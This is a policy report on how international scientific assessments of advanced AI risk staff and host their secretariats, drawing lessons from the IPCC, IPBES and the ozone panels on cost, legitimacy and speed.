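# Technical secretariats for international scientific assessments of advanced AI risk

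## What a scientific assessment is and what its secretariat does

An international scientific assessment of advanced AI is a report in which appointed experts judge what existing research shows about the technology, for governments making decisions about it. There are now two recurring assessments: the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which the UK commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and one by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), whose 40 members first met in March 2026. Each has a secretariat, the staff who manage meetings, schedules, contracts and communications and in some cases help with drafting.

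The experts need that help because they usually have other jobs. At IPBES, the intergovernmental platform that assesses biodiversity, experts volunteer their time. The platform's guide for authors, IPBES (2018), expects lead authors to give 15% of their time, chapter coordinators 20% and co-chairs 25 to 30%. The literature they have to cover in that time can be large. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing from a British think tank, puts that year's Safety Report at 220 pages and 1,451 references.

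Outside events also set the deadline. The UN Panel had to present something in Geneva on 6 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) records a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings in three months, or close to one every working day. A lead author giving 15% of their working time, the IPBES share, would have had about ten working days in that period. In an FAQ, the United Nations had promised the Panel's inaugural annual report for July. The Panel released a preliminary report instead, and the United Nations (2026) said in a press release that the first comprehensive report would come in 2027.

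### What counts as an assessment

An assessment does no new primary research. IPBES has this as a rule, though it lets authors re-analyse existing data and models to answer a specific question. AI assessments have some flexibility too. In the foreword to the 2026 Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explains that the report's scenarios and forecasts draw on new research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. This is consistent with the rule, because other organisations did the studies and the report's writers judged the results. But a support team that finds a gap in its evidence can evidently do more than call for further research.

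Most of the work is evidence synthesis, which means finding, selecting, weighing and summarising studies so that a reader can see what they jointly support. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *How can evidence best inform policy?*, which introduces a joint report with the Royal Society, uses the term for everything from a full systematic review to a rapid gathering of evidence in an emergency. An assessment adds the judgement of named experts on how far to trust the studies and where specialists disagree. Staff can do much of the synthesis, but the experts have to make the judgements, because governments are relying on the experts' standing, not the staff's.

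Testing AI models is also separate from assessment. A tester runs a system and records what it does, and an assessor reads the record. In 2025, for example, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues, who did not run those tests, report the episode and weigh it alongside other evidence on biological risk.

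The boundary between assessment and policy advice causes the most trouble. The Safety Report's founding rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), require neutrality on policy and forbid recommendations. The UN Panel's mandate asks for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) traces this separation to the UN's committee on atomic radiation, which dates from 1955. That committee evaluates radiation risks and leaves the setting of standards to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper credits this arrangement with keeping the committee's findings trusted through decades of geopolitical tension, although it also means that the committee depends on others to act.

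The line between a finding and a recommendation is harder to see in a draft. The UN Panel's Preliminary Report states that safely realising AI's benefits in education and mental health requires dedicated investment and policies that encourage fair access. A reader could read this as a finding about what those benefits depend on, or as a request for money. Someone on the support team has to notice such sentences before a delegate does.

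*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses "advanced AI" for systems that are highly capable and general purpose, meaning one system can do many kinds of task. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with weapons), malfunctions (unreliable output, or systems that escape human control) and systemic risks, such as damage to labour markets and to people's autonomy.

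### The jobs behind a report

The table below lists the tasks roughly in the order they arise, with the main kind of skill each one needs. In practice the stages overlap, and literature searching in particular continues until the evidence cut-off, the date after which new studies no longer enter the report.

| Job | What someone has to do | Skill it mostly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing scope | Propose which questions the report will answer and which it will leave to others | AI expertise |
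| Recruiting authors | Find people who cover the topics and regions; collect declarations of interest; arrange contracts | AI expertise to judge candidates, administration for the rest |
| Searching literature | Find new studies, many of them outside journals, and decide which are sound enough to cite | AI expertise |
| Drafting | Turn the experts' judgements into text that a non-specialist official can follow | AI expertise and writing skill |
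| Managing review | Send out drafts, sort the comments, record what the authors did with each | Administration, until comments conflict |
| Checking facts | Compare each claim with its source; put citations in order | AI expertise for the claims, administration for the citations |
| Translating | Commission translations and get experts to check the terms | Languages and administration, with some AI expertise |
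| Publishing | Handle layout, launch and website | Administration |
| Correcting | Receive reports of errors, decide whether the text is wrong, issue a dated fix | AI expertise to decide, administration to issue |

A committee setting an assessment's scope needs someone who knows the field well enough to say what a cut would lose. The 2026 Safety Report narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier of AI capability, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio and colleagues cite the UN Panel's broader remit as part of the reason.

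An assessment of AI differs most from older assessments in its literature search. A climate or biodiversity panel can rely on peer review, in which other specialists check a study before a journal publishes it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) points out that important AI research often appears without peer review, and that companies keep much of the most current data to themselves. The Safety Report's rules accept sources that have not been peer reviewed as long as they are of high quality. Someone therefore has to judge the quality of each of a thousand or more references, as a journal would otherwise have done, and even a good administrator cannot do this without a background in AI.

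The 2026 edition of the Safety Report listed 30 civil-society organisations and 18 companies as reviewers, along with senior advisers and nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Collecting their comments is a logistical task, but when a company and a civil-society group want opposite changes to the same paragraph, whoever summarises the dispute for the authors needs to understand it.

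Translation is easy to leave too late. The web page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) went up on 29 January 2025, but according to its log, translations of the executive summary were added on 18 February, twenty days later. IPBES requires final drafts twelve weeks before the meeting that approves them, to allow time to edit the summary, translate it into the UN's six official languages and have the experts check the result.

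A secretariat that lacks the expertise for these jobs can add a technical support unit, a small team with subject knowledge that helps authors find evidence, draft, handle review comments and check the text. In principle, the IPBES secretariat gives this support itself, but the guide says that the need often exceeds the secretariat's capacity and that a separate unit costs less. A partner institution normally hosts the unit, which has only a couple of technical and administrative staff. The two AI reports have no unit by that name. The Safety Report's writing team is separate from its secretariat, while the UN Panel's secretariat includes a few people who edit and draft.

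Official descriptions tend to make the secretariat sound more clerical than it is. Under the UK government's 2024 rules, the Safety Report's secretariat oversees "all administrative tasks", but it also advises the chair on who should write, coordinates edits after the country nominees have commented, and advises on making the text suitable for a policy audience. The chair makes the final decisions, but all of this work affects what the report says. The United Nations calls its secretariat's role "enabling", but includes substantive support whenever the Panel asks for it. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments had meant to confine the UN to administration and logistics. If a secretariat did only administrative work, the first four jobs in the table would fall to experts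 with a few days a month to spare.

### The two reports and the national institutes

The Safety Report began when governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of risks from the most advanced AI. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Countries and international organisations nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel, who comment on drafts, but the chair makes the final decisions on scope, writers and wording. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. The UK government agreed with participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settle on a suitable long-term international home.

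The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members from a list that the Secretary-General had drawn from more than 2,600 applicants. The Panel must give governments an annual report on AI's opportunities as well as its risks and impacts, excluding military uses. Between reports, it may issue thematic briefs, which are short papers on single issues. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) coordinates its secretariat. Bengio currently helps to lead this effort too, as co-chair with the journalist Maria Ressa.

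National institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened as the AI Safety Institute, is the most relevant here because it also houses Safety Report staff. An institute answers to its own government and produces the kind of evidence that the international reports assess. If it also hosts the secretariat, it both produces such evidence and supports the assessment of it. Pouget and colleagues nonetheless saw the emerging network of these institutes as a logical successor to the UK in running the Safety Report, though they considered the network's institutional future uncertain.

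Only the UN Panel is strictly intergovernmental, because governments acting together created it and appointed its members, though people often call the Safety Report intergovernmental too. The UK commissioned the Safety Report, and other governments sent nominees. The two differ less in how they are written, since UN Panel members serve in a personal capacity and the United Nations has no power to review or approve their findings. For a secretariat, the distinction matters mostly because a General Assembly resolution gives the UN Panel a standing that a change of government in one country cannot remove, whereas the Safety Report's staff depend on the UK's continued support.

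### Three tests

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied how scientific information reaches decision-makers in fields such as water management, fisheries and El Niño forecasting. They found that it influences decisions only when its audiences see it as credible, legitimate and salient, the last meaning relevant to the choices in front of them. Adapted to AI, this gives three tests for a secretariat and the report it supports:

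- **Technical credibility:** do specialists accept the facts and the reasoning as sound?
- **Political legitimacy:** do governments, including those with few AI researchers of their own, regard the process as fair?
- **Speed:** does the report arrive while its evidence still describes the systems in use?

Cash and colleagues treat timeliness as one part of salience. This report makes it a separate test because AI changes so quickly. The UN Panel's Preliminary Report, for example, cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

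An assessment cannot make up for failing one test by doing well on the other two. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), participants from developing countries began to question the assessment process because it included so few of their own scientists, a concern that better science would not have resolved. None of the cases in the 2002 study concerns AI, and according to the study, the thresholds vary by issue and over time. The framework shows designers what to examine, but not how well an assessment must do on each test.

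Meeting one of these tests can make another harder to meet, and the IPCC's line-by-line approval is the clearest example. Delegates from 195 governments must agree on each sentence of its summary for policymakers before publication. This adds a great deal of legitimacy, because a government that has argued over a sentence and accepted it will struggle to disown it later. Pouget and colleagues link this buy-in to the direct uptake of the findings in national and international policy. But the whole assessment process takes five to seven years, and approval is one of the things that slow it down. Approval can also reduce credibility because, as Velasco and colleagues note, it brings political negotiation into a scientific summary.

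A cycle of that length would be far too long for a report on AI capabilities. Even at the slower rate in the UN Panel's report, a doubling every seven months, there would be more than eight doublings in five years. The UN Panel has no such approval step, and it published its report just under four months after its first meeting. It left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards. Without the approval step, any government that dislikes a finding can correctly say that it never agreed to it.

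## How climate and biodiversity assessments staff their technical support

The IPCC splits the work behind its reports between a small permanent secretariat in Geneva and several temporary technical support units in other countries. Governments control the process through plenary sessions, where their delegates agree by consensus on outlines, budgets, timetables and final summaries. At the start of each assessment cycle they also elect a bureau of scientists, which includes the IPCC chair and two co-chairs for each of the three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III how to cut emissions. A separate task force writes the methods that countries use to count their greenhouse gases. The task force and each working group have their own technical support units.

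The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, houses the IPCC's secretariat. The secretariat's progress report, IPCC (2026), covers about five months to mid-March 2026. In that time, staff organised a plenary of 323 people in Lima, arranged travel for 454 participants in other meetings, registered four claims of errors in IPCC reports, managed the trust fund and ran online platforms for nominating authors and collecting comments. Most of this work requires conference organisers, accountants and programmers, while the climate expertise is in the technical support units. According to an IPCC job advertisement, Working Group I's unit has a science team of researchers at post-doctoral level and above, who help ensure that findings can be traced to several lines of evidence and that chapters treat the same topic consistently.

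### Who hosts and pays for the units

Governments host the units, usually in the co-chairs' home countries. The table compares the hosts in the last cycle, which ended in July 2023, with those in the current one. An archived IPCC web page lists the earlier hosts, and the panel's budget paper, IPCC (2025), lists the current ones.

| Unit | Hosts in the previous cycle | Hosts in the first half of 2025 |
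|---|---|---|
| Working Group I | France | France and China |
| Working Group II | Germany | Netherlands and Singapore |
| Working Group III | United Kingdom and India | United States and Malaysia, with German support |
| Task force on greenhouse gas inventories | Japan | Japan and Pakistan |

When a cycle ends, the co-chairs leave office, the host's commitment runs out and the team breaks up, even if the same host takes on the next cycle. Université Paris-Saclay housed Working Group I's unit in both the previous cycle and the current one, but the current team had only five people when it moved into its offices in December 2023, according to ENS Paris-Saclay, the college that provides them. Université Paris-Saclay (2023) expected about fifteen in the long term. IPCC's *Report by the Working Group I* (2026) records that more than two years after the move, the unit was still advertising for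 a science officer to fill a gap in its expertise on land ecosystems and the carbon cycle.

Japan's unit is the exception. Japan hosted it in both cycles and had put more than 20 million Swiss francs into it by the end of 2009. So the IPCC loses its teams mostly because they are tied to the co-chairs, and a host that stays committed can keep one going for decades.

The IPCC's trust fund pays for little of this. The IPCC secretary's proposed budget for 2026 was 12.2 million francs, including 3.2 million for the secretariat and 4.8 million for meetings of authors and experts. WMO and the UN Environment Programme pay the secretariat's two most senior staff directly. Host governments mostly pay for the technical support units, so there is no public total for their cost. Japan passes its money through the IPCC's accounts, which show about 990,000 francs for 2024. If the other three units each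 cost as much, the four together cost more than the secretariat. One of them, a fifteen-person team in Paris, may well cost more than Japan's.

Working Group III has had to manage without its main host. American news outlets reported in February 2025 that NASA, the US space agency, had cancelled the contract for the staff of the group's technical support unit. That August the secretary proposed a new trust fund line of 620,575 francs for the Malaysian part of the unit, to which Australia had already contributed. By March 2026, according to IPCC's *Report by the Working Group III* (2026), the unit had become "distributed", with a senior scientist in Kuala Lumpur, computing support from Singapore and two posts to fill in Luxembourg. The co-chairs thanked nine governments, including the US, for supporting it during the cycle. The first drafts of all the chapters were still on time, so the arrangement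 has some resilience. But it took a lot of improvising, and the trust fund had to pay costs that hosts normally cover.

The trust fund was an unreliable source of that money. It depends on voluntary contributions, and the US had supplied more than a quarter of them in 2024 but nothing in the first half of 2025. A fundraising paper, IPCC (2026), reports that the IPCC spent 6.9 million francs in 2025 and received 3.8 million. If contributions stay at that level and spending follows current plans, the cash will run out by the end of 2028, before the cycle ends. The IPCC's deputy secretary told a UN climate meeting that by June 2026 the organization had received only 19% of that year's budget (IPCC, 2026).

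### One chapter from outline to approval

A technical support unit helps the co-chairs run the scoping meeting, where scientists draft a report's outline, and put the result into a form that delegates can negotiate. Governments agreed the outline of Working Group II's next report in Hangzhou in February 2025, based on a draft from a scoping meeting two months earlier.

The bureau then chose 664 authors and editors for the three working groups from nearly 4,000 candidates, according to Climate Centre's *Red Cross Red Crescent joins author line-up for IPCC’s 7th global assessment* (2025). Working Group II received 249 of them to write twenty chapters, five shorter papers, an atlas and a set of technical guidelines, according to its technical support unit's IPCC newsletter. The secretariat runs the nominations website, and the unit sorts the candidates so that the bureau can balance expertise,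 region and gender.

Many of the people chosen have never worked on an IPCC report, including 59% of those in Working Group III. Working Group II's unit wrote a handbook for its authors, built a portal where chapter teams can draft together, and ran training on references, figures and the IPCC's standard terms for uncertainty. It also holds a monthly session for questions. Early-career researchers called "chapter scientists" also assist the chapter teams. The Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, is paying for 57 of them across the three working groups.

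The authors first met in Paris in December 2025, along with authors from the other working groups. On 9 February 2026 they sent the unit a rough "zero order draft". The unit compiled the chapters and two weeks later invited experts to comment on them informally.

The next draft goes to any expert who registers, and it can draw many comments. Working Group II's special report on cities, which is further along than its main report, shows the scale. Over eight weeks in late 2025, 1,365 experts submitted 32,278 comments on its first full draft, according to IPCC's *Report by the Working Group II* (2026). The unit and the secretariat had built the platform that logged them. IPCC authors have to answer every comment in writing, which at five minutes each would take about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half of one person's working time. The chapter teams started on the answers at a meeting in Oslo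 in January 2026, along with the review editors, who check that authors have dealt with comments properly. The unit supplies these editors with the record.

Governments join the experts in reviewing the second draft. For the cities report, this review was scheduled to last another eight weeks, from 8 May to 3 July 2026. The authors then revise the chapters again and finish the summary for policymakers, while the unit checks that the summary and the chapters agree.

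In the last step, government delegates approve the summary line by line. They propose changes, and authors tell them whether the chapters support the new wording. The unit's staff keep the master text and find the passage a disputed sentence is based on. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without debating their wording. The authors and the unit then correct the chapters wherever they no longer match the approved summary.

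### How a dispute over dates nearly stopped the work

Governments have not agreed when that last step should happen. At their October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, they failed for the sixth meeting in a row to set dates for the three working group reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). A group that includes many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries wants all three reports in 2028, in time for the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends late that year. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those that want more time. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, summarises their stated reasons as scientific rigour, gaps in the research, the burden of reviewing drafts and the need for wider participation.

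Governments have argued over the timetable for nearly three years, but the two sides are now only nine or ten months apart. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that remained in October. Under these, Working Group II's report would come out between July 2028 and April 2029, and Working Group III's between September 2028 and July 2029.

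Some of the arguments for more time are convincing. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* describes an earlier proposal for delegates to approve one report a month in May, June and July 2028. A country with two or three climate officials would struggle to review all three properly. But a later date would also keep the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions out of the stocktake, which may suit some governments. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty".

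These talks stalled over the IPCC's calendar, not the text of a summary. The IPCC decides both by consensus, so a few governments can hold up either one.

The dispute then spread to the budget, because paying for a given set of meetings implies a timetable. The Addis Ababa session ended with neither a budget nor a timetable. Without an agreed budget, the secretariat may not spend even the money it already has, the Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explained in a post quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the follow-up session. Governments held that session online and reached a deal on 4 December 2026, four weeks before the money would have stopped. They agreed on a partial budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again, until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working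 Group I, said that work could continue "but under very difficult conditions".

More than 30 African countries had warned that poor electricity and internet connections would make an online meeting hard for them. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten managed to take part. Such low participation weakens the legitimacy that consensus is meant to give.

Drafting continued through most of the dispute, partly because host governments were paying for the technical support units. A spending freeze would have affected authors from developing countries most, because the trust fund pays for their travel. The secretariat supported 251 participants at the Paris meeting. Hosted units can keep an assessment moving when its governments disagree, but if central funding stops, mostly authors from richer countries can still attend.

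### What the 2010 review changed

In 2010, after critics found errors in the IPCC's 2007 assessment, including a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council's report, *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), judged the assessment process successful overall but found that its management had not kept up with the size and political importance of the work. The plenary met about once a year and the bureau not much more often, so nobody had clear authority to act between meetings. Reviewers had also raised doubts about the glacier claim in the draft, which the authors had not adequately addressed.

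The council recommended an executive committee that could act between plenaries, with three independent members, some of them from outside climate science. It wanted the secretariat led by an executive director with enough scientific standing to deal with the co-chairs as an equal. It proposed limiting the chair, the director and the co-chairs to one assessment each. It also called for a conflict-of-interest policy and stronger review editors. Because the 2007 assessment had drawn about 90,000 comments, it wanted a way for authors to concentrate on the most important ones.

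Governments adopted much of this over the next two years. They created the executive committee but left out the independent members. The heads of the technical support units sit on it as advisers, and it met four times between October 2025 and March 2026. Governments also introduced a conflict-of-interest policy and a formal procedure for handling errors, and limited the chair and co-chairs to one term in the same office unless the plenary makes an exception. They did not create the post of executive director. A secretary still runs the Geneva office, and scientific authority stays with the elected bureau and its units.

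The review made the IPCC better at correcting mistakes, and a new AI secretariat could copy the error procedure almost unchanged. The term limit brings in new leaders, but because support units are tied to their co-chairs, it also makes each cycle more likely to start with a new support team. The executive committee has not prevented deadlock at the IPCC, because only the plenary can settle the budget and timetable.

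Further reform has been slow. The IPCC is supposed to review its procedures every five years. Its bureau prepared proposals in 2020, but governments postponed them because that year's session was online (executive committee minutes, IPCC 2026). When the subject came up in Bangkok in March 2026, suggestions for targeted changes gave way to calls for a comprehensive review with no end date, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that covers UN environmental talks.

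### IPBES and the ozone panels

Governments set up IPBES in 2012 and borrowed much of the IPCC's structure. It has a plenary, a bureau, a secretariat in Bonn and a trust fund of voluntary contributions, and its delegates also approve summaries line by line. IPBES usually sets up a support unit for a single assessment, whereas an IPCC unit serves a working group for a whole cycle. An institute in Japan, for example, hosted the unit for the 2023 IPBES report on invasive species. The trust fund normally pays part of the cost, and the host contributes the rest in staff time and office space.

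Technical support units with a couple of staff make for cheaper and shorter projects. IPBES put the cost of its 2019 global assessment, which about 150 experts wrote over three years, at 2.4 million US dollars, excluding the experts' unpaid time. When such a small unit closes, it leaves little behind apart from what the Bonn secretariat has recorded.

The ozone panels are smaller, and they work much more closely with the governments that use their findings. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, requires an expert assessment at least every four years. Three panels assess the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and technology and economics. The co-chairs and authors finish the reports with help from their home institutions and the treaty's secretariat in Nairobi, and governments do not approve the text line by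 line.

The technology panel also answers questions from the treaty's members every year. For instance, when a country says that its farmers still need a banned pesticide, a committee of specialists checks whether alternatives exist and recommends how much to allow, and the members then decide. Many of the specialists come from industry because companies know which substitutes work. The panel is useful because its questions are narrow and the members need the answers to make decisions. Recommending an amount is policy advice, which neither AI report may give.

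| | IPCC | IPBES | Ozone panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per assessment | Five to eight years for a full cycle | About three years for most reports | Four years, with yearly technical reports |
| Central budget | 12.2 million francs proposed for 2026; 6.9 million spent in 2025 | Roughly 10 million dollars a year | Roughly 5 million dollars a year, for the whole treaty secretariat |
| Technical support | Hosted unit for each working group | Hosted unit for most assessments | Co-chairs' institutions and the treaty secretariat |
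| Line-by-line approval | Summaries | Summaries | None |

These budgets show that the central office of a global assessment can be quite cheap. The authors' employers and the governments that host units pay most of the total cost. The budgets are not directly comparable, because each leaves out a different amount of donated work.

### What carries over to AI

Hosted units would help an AI assessment recruit. Most jobs supporting an AI report require knowledge of the field, and a unit inside a university can hire researchers who live nearby and want to stay close to research. Working Group I's unit does this in Paris and Beijing. It also planned to offer internships and projects to its host's students, some of whom may later apply for its jobs.

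A unit that closes after each assessment is a worse fit for an annual AI report. It suits donors, who can commit money for a fixed period, and bodies that publish a major report every five to eight years. But Working Group I's unit was still filling out its science team 26 months after it opened, by which time an annual AI assessment would have had to publish two reports. An AI unit would need to outlast both its chair and any single edition, as Japan's unit has.

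The IPCC has only partly solved the problem of relying on rich hosts. In the previous cycle, India was the only developing country that hosted part of a unit. The current cycle pairs hosts from different regions, so more of the staff work outside Europe and North America. Funding has shifted less than staffing, and the Malaysian part of Working Group III's unit has needed financial help from Germany, Australia and the trust fund. An AI unit close to the leading companies would probably be in the US or China, and the US has just shown how quickly a host can withdraw.

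Open review on the IPCC's scale looks impossible for a yearly report, at least if people have to sort all the comments. Working Group I is hiring an AI officer to assess tools for literature reviews, translation and processing review comments. If the tools work well, a small unit could manage a much larger review than the IPCC's experience suggests, though authors would still have to decide which objections are right.

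The ozone panels come closest to the speed that AI assessments need, and the UN Panel's thematic briefs could work similarly. But the technology panel is fast partly because it answers questions set under a treaty. Unless some body puts specific questions to the UN Panel, the Panel's staff and experts will have to guess which issues governments are about to decide.

Governments do not approve either AI report line by line, so they have one less way to block it. But the IPCC came close to a shutdown in 2026 because governments could not agree on a budget. An AI secretariat that needed unanimous consent to spend its own money would run the same risk, even if no government ever saw a draft.

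## Choosing a host for the secretariat

A secretariat is usually not a separate legal entity, so another organisation has to employ its staff, sign its contracts and hold its money. The choice of host affects the report's credibility and legitimacy, and how quickly it is produced. It also determines whom the secretariat can hire, what confidential material it can see, and what remains if the host pulls out.

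In an early proposal from 2023, Ho and colleagues called for an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI to build expert consensus on opportunities and risks. They left open whether it should be a new institution or part of an existing one, but they explained why the choice is hard. The commission would need a clear buffer between its experts and officials pursuing national interests, and to be legitimate it would need members from many regions in its main decision-making bodies. But research on advanced AI is young and contested, so a broadly representative body might struggle to agree on anything meaningful. It would also lack the established scientific discipline that helps the IPCC resist political pressure. They therefore allowed that less formal panels with less political authority might suit the pace of change better.

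### National institutes

The International AI Safety Report works roughly like an international scientific panel, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helps to provide its secretariat. A national institute can start quickly because it already employs AI specialists. For example, the interim report came out about six months after the Bletchley summit.

An institute that tests AI models may also see results that companies do not publish, but these are of limited use to an assessment because readers cannot check claims based on them. Staff who have read the results might steer an author away from a mistake, but they may not be free to explain why. A government host also has its own secrecy rules. The UK government's 2024 rules for the Safety Report call for an open and publicly known process, subject to government confidentiality and security classification.

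Legitimacy is the main weakness of a national host. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) looked at seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley summit's declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. Officials in those 118 countries have little reason to regard a British institute's report as theirs, even if its experts are excellent. The Safety Report's advisory panel of nominees reduces the problem, but one government still employs much of the staff. If that government lost interest, the team would probably break up, and a successor would have to recruit a new one.

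### The UN, its agencies and the OECD

The High-level Advisory Body, a group of experts that the UN formed in October 2023, wanted the UN to host the assessment. It proposed a small new AI office in the UN Secretariat, close to the Secretary-General. Staff from this office and from agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO would support a scientific panel, which would also work with the OECD.

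One reason to choose the UN as host was that it could offer a "safe harbour" where researchers from rival countries and companies could compare what they know. The advisory body also observed that many UN entities work on some part of AI but none covers the whole subject, which is a reason to draw staff from several of them. The panel would publish an annual report, a quarterly research digest, and extra reports when new risks emerged. A team on loan from other jobs would have trouble keeping up with that workload.

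A UN office has the strongest claim to legitimacy because nearly every government is a UN member, but many people expect it to be slow. For this reason, Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2024 to divide the work. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on an OECD website, summarises their proposal. The UN would bring governments together on broad policy questions, which might take time. Another organisation would assess extreme risks from powerful systems and publish more often, and its findings would feed into the UN's work.

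The UN Panel sits inside the UN but reported quickly, without an approval step. So the delay that people associate with the UN comes largely from governments negotiating text, which would slow down any host. A UN office may still be slow to hire, and companies may be unwilling to share secrets with a body that answers to 193 states.

A specialised agency such as ITU has its own staff, budget and governing body, so it could set up a team without waiting for the UN Secretariat. But an agency that hosted the assessment would have an interest in findings that made its own programmes look important, and rival agencies would be quick to point this out. Oweke describes UN entities competing for shrinking donor funds, fighting over mandates and lobbying governments to strengthen their own position.

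The OECD has experienced policy analysts and already contributes research to the Safety Report, but its limited membership is a problem. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) compares secretariats for the international AI summits that began at Bletchley. It finds that a permanent secretariat inside an international organisation offers the best continuity, but that countries outside the organisation may not trust it, and gives China's absence from the OECD as the example. This objection is stronger for a scientific assessment, because the staff influence what the text says, whereas a summit secretariat mostly organises meetings and tracks commitments.

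### Universities and scientific societies

A university or independent institute under contract can recruit researchers who would not apply to a ministry or the UN. It has little political standing, so its legitimacy comes from whoever commissions it. It also has conflicts of interest to declare, since industry funds much of AI research. If the host withdraws, the commissioning body can offer the contract to another institution. This is easier than replacing a government as host, although the staff may not move.

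A scientific society is a less obvious candidate. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus among scientists. Bommasani considers the Safety Report the best synthesis available and wants it to keep that role, but argues that no established process forms consensus. Bommasani argues that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, could provide one because researchers respect it and many of them attend. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

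The proposal starts with cheap pilots. A standing working group would meet throughout the year, and a special track would invite papers that survey expert opinion or explain why studies conflict. The conference would also hold debates and survey researchers before and after the event. Two suggested topics are which tests of AI models are sound enough for regulators to use, and how a law should define the models it covers.

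Bommasani expects some researchers to object that the field is too divided, and answers that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it. This is plausible for narrow technical questions, which the paper proposes to address first.

Industry influence is harder to deal with. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding, and that industry is well represented among its attendees and leaders. The paper suggests managing this much as the conference manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But peer-review rules keep a conflicted reviewer away from a particular paper. They offer much less protection when the conference itself relies on money from the companies whose products it is judging.

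NeurIPS would therefore make a poor host for a secretariat, but it could be a valuable source of survey data for one. Assessments often have to report that experts disagree, and a good survey would show whether the field is evenly split or only a handful of people dissent.

### Splitting the work between hosts

The remaining option is to put administration in one place and technical support in another, as the IPCC does. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, set out a version for the UN while governments were still negotiating. A council of 40 governments would approve the experts and the final report, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would draft the report, using work from four specialist groups.

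Each group would have a vice-chair from an institution with relevant knowledge. The paper suggested AISI for capabilities and risks, acting on behalf of the wider network of national institutes. ITU, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme could fill the other three posts. This was meant to provide continuity, because experts would serve two-year terms and the workload might lead some to leave after one, whereas an institution would retain knowledge of how the last report was written. AISI already had considerable experience from the first Safety Report.

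Making AISI a vice-chair would help the assessment avoid losing experience, as the IPCC does at the end of each cycle. But a vice-chair helps lead a group and can influence its findings, so AISI, an arm of one government, would be helping to judge evidence it had partly produced. A technical support contract would preserve most of that experience without giving AISI a formal say.

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues also favour a mixed arrangement for the summits, with a small permanent team plus staff appointed by each host country. They warn that when each host runs everything itself, records become patchy and knowledge is lost between meetings.

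The drawbacks of splitting the secretariat between two hosts are that the staff work for two employers under different rules, and that someone has to decide which employer controls the master text. The main advantage is that one half can continue if the other loses its host, as happened in the IPCC's Working Group III.

The table compares the options. The entries are judgements, since only a few of these hosts have ever run an AI assessment.

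| Host | Credibility | Legitimacy | Speed and hiring | Confidential material | If the host withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | High, except when judging its own tests | Weak beyond partner countries | Fast; already has specialists | Best access, but can publish little of it | Team probably breaks up |
| UN office | Depends on the panel's experts | Strongest | Slow to hire; can publish quickly if governments do not approve the text | Poor | Unlikely during the mandate; budget cuts are the bigger risk |
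| Specialised agency | Good in its own field | Strong, but rival agencies may object | Can use its own staff and budget | Poor | Its governing body can change priorities |
| OECD | Good, especially on economics | Weak among non-members | Fairly fast; has analysts | Some, through members | Members can end the programme |
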